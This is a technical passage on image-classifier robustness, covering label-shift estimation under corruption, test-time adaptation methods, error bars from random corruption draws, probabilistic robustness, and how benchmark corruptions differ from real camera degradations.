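The first step is to measure the classifier's errors on labelled images that it did not train on. The result is a confusion matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the share of images of class $j$ that the classifier labels as class $i$. The next step is to run the classifier on the new, unlabelled images and record the share of predictions for each class, $\hat{q}$. Under label shift, the images within each class look the same as before, so the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates. The true proportions $q$ must then satisfy

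$$\hat{q}=C\,q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=C^{-1}\hat{q}.$$

Take a classifier that recognises hares and mopeds 90% of the time each. If hares make up a share $s$ of the new images, the share of "hare" predictions is

$$0.9s+0.1(1-s)=0.1+0.8s.$$

If 74% of the predictions are "hare", then $s$ is 80%. With equal numbers of hares and mopeds in the training data, the ratios $q(y)/p(y)$ are 1.6 for hares and 0.4 for mopeds. Lipton and colleagues retrain the classifier with these ratios as weights on the training images, which makes it favour hares in doubtful cases.

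The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but $C$ must have an inverse, which means the classifier must respond differently to each class. Less accurate classifiers make the estimate less precise. A one-point error in the share of predictions becomes a 1.25-point error in $s$ if the classifier is 90% accurate on each class, and a ten-point error if it is 55% accurate.

### How corruption breaks the estimate

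Now suppose that the new images are still half hares and half mopeds, but that a corruption lowers the accuracy on mopeds to 60% and leaves hares at 90%. The classifier labels 90% of the hares and 40% of the mopeds "hare", so "hare" makes up 65% of its predictions. Using the confusion matrix from clean images, black-box shift estimation gives

$$s=\frac{0.65-0.1}{0.8}=68.75\%,$$

although the true share is 50%. Retraining with the resulting weights, 1.375 for hares and 0.625 for mopeds, would push the classifier further towards "hare" when it already gives that answer too often.

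The same 65% could have other causes.

| Situation | Hares recognised | Mopeds recognised | True share of hares | "Hare" predictions | Estimated share of hares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, more hares | 90% | 90% | 68.75% | 65% | 68.75% |
| Corruption harms mopeds only | 90% | 60% | 50% | 65% | 68.75% |
| Corruption harms both equally | 75% | 75% | 80% | 65% | 68.75% |

The predictions alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. The two changes can also cancel out. If corruption lowers accuracy only on mopeds and the true share of hares falls to 20%, exactly half of the predictions are "hare", as on the balanced clean data. Lipton and colleagues propose comparing the distributions of predictions to detect label shift, but that test would detect neither change here.

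An unseen class causes a similar error. If a fifth of the images show a new animal that the classifier always labels "hare", and the rest are clean and evenly split between hares and mopeds, the estimated share of hares is 62.5%.

Lipton and colleagues suggest their method as one of the first things to try, even when the label-shift assumption does not hold, but the example above is a reason for caution when image quality may have changed. They also describe a check that weights the labelled images by the estimated ratios and tests whether their features then match those of the new images. Clean photographs will usually not match noisy ones under any weighting, so a mismatch would show that something besides the class proportions has changed. However, the check does not provide the correct proportions.

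In the example, measuring the confusion matrix on images with the same corruption would change the equation to $0.4+0.5s=0.65$, which gives the correct share of 50%. An operator who knows the type and severity of the corruption can add it to labelled clean images. If the corruption is unknown, the operator would have to label some of the new images.

### Adapting to unlabelled corrupted images

Unlabelled images can also help a classifier cope with the corruption itself. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that benchmarks such as ImageNet-C understate how robust many systems could be. The standard test scores each image as if the classifier had never been exposed to the corruption. But a car's camera in a sandstorm or a hospital's new scanner produces many images with the same defect, which the system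 could use to adjust.

Their adjustment uses batch normalisation, a step in many networks that keeps internal features on a standard scale. It subtracts a feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, normally using values saved from training. Corruption shifts the features, so the saved values no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues replaced them with a blend of the training values and values from $n$ corrupted images. For the mean, the blend is

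$$\bar{\mu}=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}}+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}},$$

where a larger $N$ gives more weight to training. The variance follows the same formula. The method needs no labels and leaves the network's learned weights unchanged.

The table shows mCE on ImageNet-C, where lower is better. AugMix and DeepAugment are methods that alter the training images. Full adaptation used all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity for the standard ResNet-50, and 4,096 for the other two networks.

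| Network | No adaptation | 8 images | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

The standard ResNet-50's average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.6% with eight images and to 50.7% with full adaptation. All 25 networks in a public library improved, typically by about ten points of mCE. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found that the same adjustment helps. The learned weights stayed the same, so the networks must still have been extracting useful features from the corrupted images, and part of the original drop in accuracy came from the wrong scale.

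However, when Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruption types and severities together, adaptation lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because no single correction suits them all. Networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images did not benefit, and the mCE of the largest one rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Adaptation is therefore most likely to help a network that has modest training data and a lasting defect in its images.

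The method also benefits from ImageNet-C having the same number of images in every class, which may not be true of a real image stream.

### Why adaptation depends on class proportions

Batch normalisation treats a shift in a feature's mean the same way whether noise or the objects in the pictures caused it. Suppose a feature averages 2 for hares and 0 for mopeds. In balanced training data its mean is 1, so subtracting the mean leaves hares at +1 and mopeds at −1. A corruption then adds 3 to the feature's value in every image.

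| Mean subtracted | Hares | Mopeds |
|---|---|---|
| Training mean, 1 | +4 | +2 |
| Mean of a balanced corrupted batch, 4 | +1 | −1 |
| Mean of a corrupted batch with only hares, 5 | 0 | none in batch |
| Mean of a corrupted batch with only mopeds, 3 | none in batch | 0 |

With a balanced batch, adaptation restores the original values exactly. With one class per batch, hares and mopeds both end up at 0, so adaptation removes the difference the classifier needs to tell them apart.

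Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *NOTE* on severity-5 corruptions, using a ResNet-18 and batches of 64 images. They tested CIFAR-10-C in random order and again with images of the same class close together, and they sorted ImageNet-C by class. The harm comes from the class proportions within each batch, so it can occur even when the totals for each class stay the same.

Besides re-estimated batch statistics, they tested Tent, which also adjusts each normalisation layer's scale and offset to lower the entropy of the predictions. For class probabilities $p_k$, entropy is $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$. It is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. Lowering it therefore makes the predictions more confident. The table shows error in percent.

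| Method | CIFAR-10-C, random order | CIFAR-10-C, classes grouped | ImageNet-C, random order | ImageNet-C, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| New batch statistics | 21.6 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

New batch statistics halved the error on CIFAR-10-C when the test images came in one order and raised it by 31 points when they came in the other. They also raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4% on frames from real drives that researchers had altered to look rainy. Traffic naturally produces runs of similar objects in such frames.

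NOTE, Gong and colleagues' method, avoids most of the harm. It corrects the normalisation separately for each image, and only when the image's statistics differ strongly from those in training. It also adapts on a small stored set of images that it keeps balanced by predicted class. The per-image correction alone reduced the error on CIFAR-10-C to 24.6% in either order, so most of the gain does not depend on a balanced batch. However, the network must be trained with this correction, so an operator cannot add it to an existing model without retraining it.

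### Collapse and the choice of settings

Lowering entropy is also risky because a classifier that labels every image "hare" with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, whatever the images show. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022) found in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* that Tent could drift towards giving every image the same label on class-ordered data while its entropy fell much as it does in successful adaptation, so an operator without labels would see no warning.

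When Boudiaf and colleagues chose Tent's settings for one kind of data and used them on another, Tent lowered accuracy by 66 points in the worst case. With settings chosen for good average performance over twelve varied conditions, Tent averaged 49.7% on new tests, compared with 52.1% for the unadapted ResNet-50. But when they used the same settings on another organisation's ResNet-50, Tent averaged 28.5%, compared with 53.4% without adaptation.

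Their alternative, LAME, adjusts only the network's outputs. Within a batch, it makes images with similar representations more likely to get the same class. This works well when a batch contains few classes, and LAME raised the two networks' averages to 55.7% and 57.7%. It gives little benefit on balanced data in random order. In Gong and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, LAME lowered the error from 42.3% to 36.2% when images were grouped by class but raised it to 44.1% when they were in random order.

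Replacing batch normalisation with group or layer normalisation removes one cause of failure, because these layers calculate their statistics from each image separately. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that networks with these layers adapted more steadily under class imbalance, small batches and mixed corruptions. Strong corruption can still cause collapse without class imbalance. Their ResNet-50 with group normalisation collapsed to predicting one class under severity-5 Gaussian noise, even with the classes in random order, but adapted normally at severity 3.

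To keep adaptation stable, SAR ignores images with very uncertain predictions, favours weights for which small changes have little effect on prediction entropy, and resets the network if entropy becomes suspiciously low. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR, and the extended version had the highest average accuracy of the methods the paper compared on ImageNet-C under extreme class imbalance.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

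Severe failures still occur in recent results, but they are not inevitable. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (2025) combined mixed corruptions with increasingly uneven class proportions, and DeYO, an existing adaptation method, fell below 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C.

In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Amar and Lindenbaum (2026) tested a vision transformer on the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions, one after another, at severity 5. Under each corruption, 50 classes had 100 images each and the other 950 had one each, so about 84% of the images came from 5% of the classes. The 50 common classes changed with each corruption.

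The baseline trains a student network on the predictions of a slowly changing teacher, so an early bias towards a few classes can reinforce itself. SCALAR adds a store of recent predictions (1,024 on ImageNet-C) and rescales them until the class totals approach chosen proportions. The student then trains partly on the rescaled predictions. The table gives average error in percent over three runs.

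| Adaptation speed | Baseline | SCALAR, equal proportions | SCALAR, true proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8 | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| Medium | 48.3 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Low | 47.5 | 49.1 | 48.2 |

At high speed, the baseline collapsed in two of the three runs. Assuming equal class proportions prevented this even though the assumption was badly wrong, and knowing the true proportions improved the result by only two more points. At low speed, where the baseline was stable, the false assumption lowered the result by 1.6 points. A rough guess at the class proportions is therefore useful mainly for preventing collapse.

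By contrast, *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) found that class order had little effect on accuracy. It tested six adaptation methods on vision transformers with low-precision weights, using all of ImageNet-C. Moving from random order to nearly sorted classes lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and only T3A ended below the unadapted accuracy of 47.55%. The best method, QuAR, scored 54.55% in random order and 54.73% with nearly sorted classes. Vision transformers normally use layer normalisation, which may explain part of the difference from the 2022 results, but the adaptation methods differ too.

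Another test is to change the class proportions but leave the images clean, since a method that corrects for corruption should then do nothing. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) reports this test for its own method, TALOR. Accuracy changed by less than half a point even when the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest.

Some methods estimate the current class proportions as they adapt. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) describes one called ROID, which averages the predictions in a batch and moves that average towards equal proportions. Corruption can bias this estimate just as it biases black-box shift estimation. In the earlier example, a balanced batch would appear to be about 65% hares before ROID moves the average towards equal proportions.

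Confidence is a poor warning sign for any method that lowers entropy. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tent's calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, tripled during adaptation to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, even though the corruption stayed the same. Amar and Lindenbaum instead track how many classes the model is effectively using. That number falls before and during a collapse, but it also falls when the camera captures fewer kinds of object. A small labelled sample can distinguish these cases. A hundred labelled images give an accuracy estimate with a standard error of at most five points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a loss of one or two points.

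## What does averaging over random corruption draws show?

Averaging over draws gives a classifier's accuracy on a particular set of test images, largely free of random variation in which pixels a mask hides or which noise pattern an image gets. It only slightly reduces the error from using a limited number of test images, and doesn't reduce the error from training the network only once. Ravula and colleagues averaged over ten draws, and their published error bars cover only the variation between draws.

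### Why the same image can be right under one mask and wrong under another

Each mask changes the scores that a linear classifier compares. Suppose that a photograph of a hare scores higher for "hare" than for the next class by an average of 0.05 over all possible masks, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If this lead is normally distributed, it is negative for 31% of masks, and the classifier gets the photograph wrong under those masks. If a second photograph has an average lead of 0.3 and the same standard deviation, the classifier gets it wrong under only about one mask in 740.

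Let $p_i$ be the probability that the classifier gets image $i$ right under a random corruption draw. It is 0.69 for the first photograph and almost 1 for the second. With only one draw per image, the two photographs look the same if the classifier happens to get both right.

### The variance of measured accuracy

Take $n$ test images and $K$ independent draws for each. For image $i$, the share of draws that the classifier gets right has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/K$. The images also differ in difficulty, which adds the variance of $p_i$ between images. Averaging over $n$ independently chosen images divides the total by $n$:

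$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{measured accuracy})=\frac{1}{n}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{K}\right].$$

More draws shrink only the second term, while more images shrink both. With one draw per image, the bracket simplifies to $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the overall accuracy, so the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage already includes the random variation from the corruption draws.

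The formula requires a separate draw for each image, which is how Ravula and colleagues applied their corruptions. If a program used one mask for the whole test set, an unusually easy or hard mask would affect every image, and adding images would not average out the effect.

### What the error bar at 90% masking covers

At 90% masking, Ravula and colleagues give the student's accuracy as 82.96% with a standard error of 0.08 points, from ten draws on the same 5,000 images. Because the images stayed the same, this standard error reflects only the second term of the formula:

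$$0.0008^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{5{,}000\times 10},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)\approx 0.032.$$

Two draws give different results for image $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so they disagree on about 6% of the images. Most of these disagreements cancel in the average, so the accuracy for a single draw of the whole set varies by only about 0.25 points.

The same calculation for other published standard errors shows how much the luck of the draw depends on the corruption and the network.

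| Network and corruption | Published standard error (points) | Images on which two draws disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Student, noise with σ = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| Student, 90% masking | 0.08 | 6% |
| Supervised network, 90% masking | 0.09 | 8% |
| Student, noise with σ = 0.5 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Supervised network, noise with σ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 20% |

Each standard error comes from only ten values, so the percentages could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The overall pattern is plausible because almost invisible noise should rarely change an answer and strong noise should change many.

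The error from sampling images is much larger. At 82.96% accuracy, $a(1-a)$ is 0.141, which leaves about 0.109 for the variance between images. The standard error for 5,000 images is then:

- 0.53 points with one draw per image
- 0.47 points with ten draws
- still 0.47 points with unlimited draws

A standard error of 0.47 points gives a 95% interval from about 82.0% to 83.9%. To reduce the standard error to the published 0.08 points, Ravula and colleagues would have needed about 176,000 test images with ten draws each. Ten draws on 5,000 images take as much computation as one draw on 50,000 images, which would have given a standard error of 0.17 points. In practice, extra draws take little effort compared with obtaining new labelled images, so repeating the draws is reasonable as long as readers understand that the resulting error bar doesn't cover all the uncertainty.

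These figures treat the images as a simple random sample. ImageNet-100 has exactly 50 validation images per class, so the error is somewhat smaller if only those 100 classes matter, but larger if the results are meant to generalise to other classes.

The published error of 0.08 measures how much the result would change with new masks on the same 5,000 photographs. A reader who wants to know how the student would do on new photographs needs the larger figure. Papers also differ in what they print after the plus-or-minus sign. Ravula and colleagues print one standard error, while *SwordBench* prints two standard errors, calculated over five random seeds.

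### The five unseen classes

The relabelled-class test has far fewer images, 250 if Ravula and colleagues used all the validation images of its five classes. At an accuracy of 70%, chosen here for illustration, the standard error with one draw is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{250}}\approx 2.9\text{ points}.$$

Ten draws would lower this to about 2.6 points if draws account for the same share of the variance as at 90% masking. Ravula and colleagues left the error bars off their masking curves for this test because the standard error was insignificant. Omitting them is reasonable for the variation between draws, which would contribute only about 0.4 points in this example, but not for the variation from sampling images.

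The choice of classes adds more uncertainty. Suppose the accuracies on the five classes were 95%, 85%, 75%, 55% and 40%. Their average would be 70% and their standard deviation 22 points, so the standard error for an average over five randomly chosen classes would be 10 points. Since Ravula and colleagues picked the classes by hand, this figure is only a rough guide to how the result would change with another five.

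### Comparing two classifiers on the same draws

The difference in accuracy between two classifiers can be much more precise than either accuracy alone if both receive the same images with the same masks. Some photographs are hard for almost any network, and some masks happen to hide the most useful pixels. These effects lower both accuracies, so they largely cancel out in the difference.

With one draw per image, only the images on which the classifiers differ matter. Let $b$ be the number that only classifier A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

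$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose A is 83% accurate and B is 82% accurate on the same 5,000 images, with $b=225$ images that only A classifies correctly and $c=175$ that only B does. The paired standard error is 0.40 points, so the one-point lead is 2.5 standard errors. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a standard error of 0.76 points, and the same lead looks like it could be chance.

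With several draws, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each image, subtract B's share of correct draws from A's. An image that A gets right in nine of ten draws and B in six contributes 0.3.
2. Average these differences over the images to get the difference in accuracy.
3. Divide their standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ to get the standard error.

The ten draws of one image count as a single observation here. Treating them as ten separate images would make the standard error too small.

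Ravula and colleagues do not publish results for each image, so readers cannot do this calculation for their networks. It isn't necessary for their main result, because the student's lead of 8.8 points at 90% masking is about twelve times the unpaired standard error of 0.73 points.

On the chest X-rays, however, the published error bars do not show that the student's lead under masking is reliable. The lead was 1.9 points, more than six times the standard error of the difference implied by the two accuracies' published standard errors of 0.20 and 0.23 points. But those figures leave out the uncertainty from sampling the test images. The test set has only 624 images, and including that uncertainty raises the unpaired standard error of the difference to about 1.9 points, roughly the size of the lead. A paired comparison might still show a reliable difference.

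### Variation between training runs

Training also randomizes the order of the images, the crops and the initial weights of any new layer, so training twice by the same method produces two networks with different accuracies. If the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is $s$, an average over $R$ runs has an additional variance of $s^2/R$. Using more test images or corruption draws does not reduce this term.

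Ravula and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between training runs, but one of their side experiments suggests that this variation may matter. A probe trained only on clean images, used unchanged with the student for each masking rate, scored 80.1% at 50% masking, 76.4% at 75% and 78.1% at 90%. The student at 90% masking scored 1.7 points higher than the one at 75%, despite having fewer visible pixels. Random variation in which pixels were masked is too small to explain this gap, and both students classified the same photographs. Chance differences between the two training runs are a likely cause, although the masking rate could also affect how closely a student matches its teacher. With probes trained on masked images, accuracy fell steadily as masking increased, so the student's main results may be less sensitive to the training run.

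The variation matters most for small improvements. Siedel and colleagues' small lead on CIFAR-10-C, for example, comes from the best of three runs. If results are normally distributed across runs, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, choosing the best run would inflate the result by about a quarter of a point. Reporting the mean and spread over several runs of each method avoids this bias.

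### Saved corruptions and fresh draws

Hendrycks and Dietterich built random variation into their corruptions because real ones vary even at a fixed intensity. ImageNet-C, however, has only one saved draw for each image, corruption type and severity. The saved files make results repeatable and allow paired comparisons between networks from different papers.

Using a single saved draw of the random corruption adds little error to accuracy measured on 50,000 images. If a classifier is right on one draw and wrong on another for 6% of the images, the choice of draw contributes a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points for each corruption and severity. Averaging over many corrupted versions of the set reduces this error further.

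Researchers who repeatedly choose methods by their scores on the same files can end up with methods that suit those particular noise patterns. With a standard error of 0.08 points, the best of a hundred equally good methods would gain only about 0.2 points from luck, assuming their luck is independent. A network that trains on the saved files could gain much more by memorising them. Fresh draws would expose a method that depends on particular noise patterns, but not one overfitted to the underlying photographs, which stay the same.

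File compression can have a larger effect than the random draw. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested networks on the released ImageNet-C files and on the same corruptions applied in memory, without saving the images. Accuracy was lower on the released files, which the paper calls "significantly harder", and it attributes the gap to JPEG compression artefacts. Compression changes white noise only subtly to the eye, but the change was enough to reduce accuracy on several corruption types.

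*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the in-memory and on-disk versions as different tests. It reports separate results for each for most corruption types, including all the kinds of noise.

The released files differ from fresh draws in both their random pattern and their compression, so a gap in scores could come from either. A third test, on fresh images compressed with the same JPEG settings, separates the two effects. If its score matches the score on the released files, compression explains the gap. Saving several draws in an uncompressed format would avoid both the compression damage and the dependence on a single draw.

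### What the average hides

An average accuracy of 70% can describe two different classifiers. One gets each image right in 70% of draws, so a majority vote over several pictures of the same object under the same conditions would correct most of its errors. The other gets the same 70% of images right in every draw and always gets the rest wrong, so taking another picture will not help.

Ravula and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 82.96% for their student, with a standard error of 0.08 points. These figures are not enough to determine how many images are unstable, meaning the student classifies them correctly in some draws but not in others. If every unstable image were right in half of the draws, 13% of the images would be unstable and 77% would always be right. If every unstable image were right in 90% of the draws, 36% would be unstable and 51% would always be right, with the same mean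 and standard error.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, measure this reliability directly. They choose a tolerance $\rho$ and count the images that the classifier gets right with a probability of at least $1-\rho$:

$$\text{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[p_i\ge 1-\rho\big].$$

The bold term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\rho=0.05$, an image counts only if the classifier classifies it correctly in at least 95% of draws.

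They tested networks on CIFAR-10 with 100 random noise draws per image. The noise was mild, changing each intensity by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares standard training, adversarial training with an attack called PGD, and their own method, which concentrates training on the draws with the highest loss.

| Training | Average accuracy over draws (%) | Right in at least 95% of draws (%) | Right in at least 99% of draws (%) |
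|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.31 | 84.20 | 79.17 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.15 | 82.90 | 82.32 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 93.77 | 90.63 | 88.55 |

Standard training beats adversarial training by seven points on average and by 1.3 points at the 95% threshold, but trails it by three points at the 99% threshold. The standard network gets more images right, but it gets a sizeable share of them right only some of the time. A user who needs an object to be classified correctly almost every time might therefore prefer the adversarially trained network, despite its lower average.

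Extra draws matter more for this measure than for the average. With 100 draws, an image whose true probability of being classified correctly is 97% still passes the 99% threshold about one time in five. With ten draws, an image whose probability is 90% is classified correctly in all ten in 35% of tests, so ten draws are too few to apply a 95% threshold reliably. Measuring very rare failures requires other methods, because a classifier that makes no errors in 100 draws could still have a true error rate as high as 3%. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a series of more common events.

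### Probabilistic robustness and PRBench

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a classifier's answer remains correct under random changes to an image. For one image, this probability is $p_i$, defined using explicitly stated limits on the changes and an explicitly stated distribution over them. Probabilistic robustness lies between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 networks trained by standard, adversarial and noise-based methods on seven datasets. It reports the average probability and the share of images whose probability exceeds a threshold, but counts only images that the network classifies correctly when clean. The table shows its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of at most 0.03. The last column is the share above the threshold multiplied by clean accuracy, which approximates the share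 among all test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average probability (%) | Right in at least 95% of draws, clean-correct images (%) | Same, all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 97.64 | 93.48 | 88.7 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 97.02 | 91.4 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 99.63 | 98.73 | 82.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose. In this example, whether that holds depends on which images are counted. Adversarial training ranks first among clean-correct images but last among all images, because the adversarially trained network already gets about 16% of them wrong without noise. Under stronger noise, with changes of up to 0.12, it leads among all images too, with an average of about 80%, compared with 66% for training on uniform noise and 45%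 for standard training.

They criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including images that the network misclassifies when clean, arguing that being "robustly wrong" is not meaningful robustness. However, Robey and colleagues' formula compares each answer with the true label, so an image that stays wrong gets no credit. The objection would be sound for a measure that rewards unchanged answers. Counting all images measures how often a user gets reliable correct answers. If only images classified correctly when clean are counted, the result measures how well correct answers withstand noise. Readers can estimate the first measure from the second if clean accuracy is also reported.

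*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the PRBench protocol to two networks on PathMNIST, a set of small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.68%, but its average probability of staying correct was 77.03% under changes in colour saturation and only 40.20% under motion blur. ResNet-50 scored 72.32% under defocus blur, six points more than ResNet-18, but only half a point more under motion blur. With 7,180 test images, a half-point difference is within sampling error unless a paired comparison shows otherwise. These averages do not show whether motion blur makes the same images fail in every draw or different images fail in different draws.

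The result also depends on the assumed distribution of the noise. In *PRBench*, the network with standard training had an average probability of 76.19% under uniform noise of up to 0.08 but only 61.88% under Gaussian noise with the same limit. Wang and colleagues point out that the true distribution is rarely known, and propose reporting the lowest value over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of plausible distributions:

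$$\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}}\;P_{\delta\sim\omega}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the random change to image $x$, drawn from the distribution $\omega$. Training a flexible noise generator to cause as many errors as possible within a fixed limit gives an estimate of the minimum. The generator can use the same distribution for every image or adapt it to each one, as when a camera produces more noise in dark areas. Allowing it to adapt can only lower the minimum.

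$\mathcal{P}$ largely determines how strict the test is. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains one distribution, the test measures ordinary probabilistic robustness. If it contains every distribution within the limit, including those that always produce the same change, the test measures adversarial robustness. For a particular camera, a set based on measurements of its noise in different light would be more realistic than either extreme.

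## Do corruption scores predict performance on real-world distortions?

Corruption scores predict fairly well which models cope better with real distortions. They predict much less reliably how much accuracy a model will lose or how much a training method will help, and they cannot show that a system is safe in a particular place. Much of the direct evidence comes from tasks other than classification. Benchmark results differ from real-world performance partly because cameras and weather degrade images differently from benchmark software.

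### Noise in a real camera

Benchmark Gaussian noise has the same strength everywhere in an image, and its value at one pixel tells nothing about the next. In a camera, a random number of photons reaches each sensor cell and the electronics add noise of their own. Wang and colleagues note that sensors are most sensitive to such noise in low light. If a cell collects $N$ electrons on average and the electronics add noise with standard deviation $r$, the total noise has a standard deviation of

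$$\sqrt{N+r^2}.$$

The noise therefore grows with brightness, though more slowly than the signal. The camera then applies a tone curve, roughly a square root, which brightens dark areas and amplifies the noise in them. The table shows the resulting σ for a hypothetical sensor with $r$ = 5 electrons. In good light, white corresponds to 10,000 electrons. In poor light, the camera amplifies the signal 64 times, so white corresponds to 156 electrons.

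| Stored intensity | σ in good light | σ with 64-fold amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (white) | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 (dark) | 0.005 | 0.09 |

In good light, the tone curve makes the noise almost equal in dark and bright areas, so a constant σ is a harmless simplification. In poor light, dark areas are about twice as noisy as white ones, so a hare in shadow is noisier than the sky behind it.

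Image size matters more, because shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 averages about 320 original pixels into each new one, which divides independent noise by 18. Even the noise level of 0.09 in the table would fall to 0.005, whereas the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a σ of 0.08. Noise as strong as the benchmark's is therefore realistic mainly when an object fills only a small part of the frame and the program crops the image to that object at full resolution.

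In real images, however, neighbouring pixels share some of their noise, because each sensor cell measures only one colour and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring cells, a step called demosaicing. Averaging four pixels halves the σ of independent noise, but lowers it by only 21% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. After demosaicing, denoising software removes fine grain and leaves larger blotches, and compression adds block patterns.

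These steps move the noise from fine detail towards coarse structure. Yin and colleagues found that training on independent noise helped mainly at high frequencies and made networks slightly worse at the lowest, so it may help less with a real camera's processed noise. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* points out that better perceived quality does not necessarily improve recognition, so cleaner-looking pictures may not be easier to classify.

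### Blur and fog depend on distance

ImageNet-C's defocus blur treats the whole picture alike. A real lens focused at distance $s$ spreads a point at distance $d$ into a disc with diameter

$$c=\frac{Af}{s-f}\cdot\frac{|d-s|}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length and $A$ the width of the lens opening. Take a 50 mm lens with a 25 mm opening, focused at 2 metres, on a camera with a sensor 36 mm wide. In a picture 224 pixels wide, an object at 2 metres is sharp, one at 4 metres has a blur disc of 2 pixels and the distant background one of 4 pixels. If the hare is in focus, the blur mostly removes background and may do little harm. If the camera has focused on the grass in front, the hare is blurred and the grass supplies sharp but irrelevant detail. Uniform blur represents neither case.

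Synthetic motion blur also differs from real motion blur. A moving moped can be blurred in front of a sharp street, and a shaking hand moves the camera along a curve. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) points out that the corruption benchmark for object detection uses straight-line blur. The benchmark also does not account for the uncertainty that blur creates about an object's location, which matters for drawing a box around the moped but not for naming it.

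Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If a clear scene has brightness $J$ and the fog itself has brightness $L$, the camera records

$$J e^{-\beta d}+L\big(1-e^{-\beta d}\big).$$

Real fog reduces contrast more for distant objects. With a fog density $\beta$ of 0.03 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 5%. ImageNet-C's fog has a random pattern unrelated to distance. This difference hardly matters for a close-up of a single object, because everything important is about equally far away, but it matters much more for a street scene, where distances vary.

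### Combined faults and missing data

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, but photographing a dark scene causes several at once. The camera keeps its shutter open longer, which adds motion blur, and amplifies the signal, which adds noise. It then denoises and compresses the image.

A classifier's accuracy on images with both blur and noise can't be calculated from its accuracy on images with each fault alone. If blur and noise each left a classifier with 80% of its correct answers, and the two effects were independent, 64% would remain with both. The share could be higher if both faults destroy the same fine detail, or lower if the classifier relies on coarse structure under noise and on something else under blur. Continuously Changing Corruptions, a test set that Wang and colleagues describe, applies corruptions in pairs. But it chooses the pairs at random, whereas darkness tends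 to produce blur and noise together.

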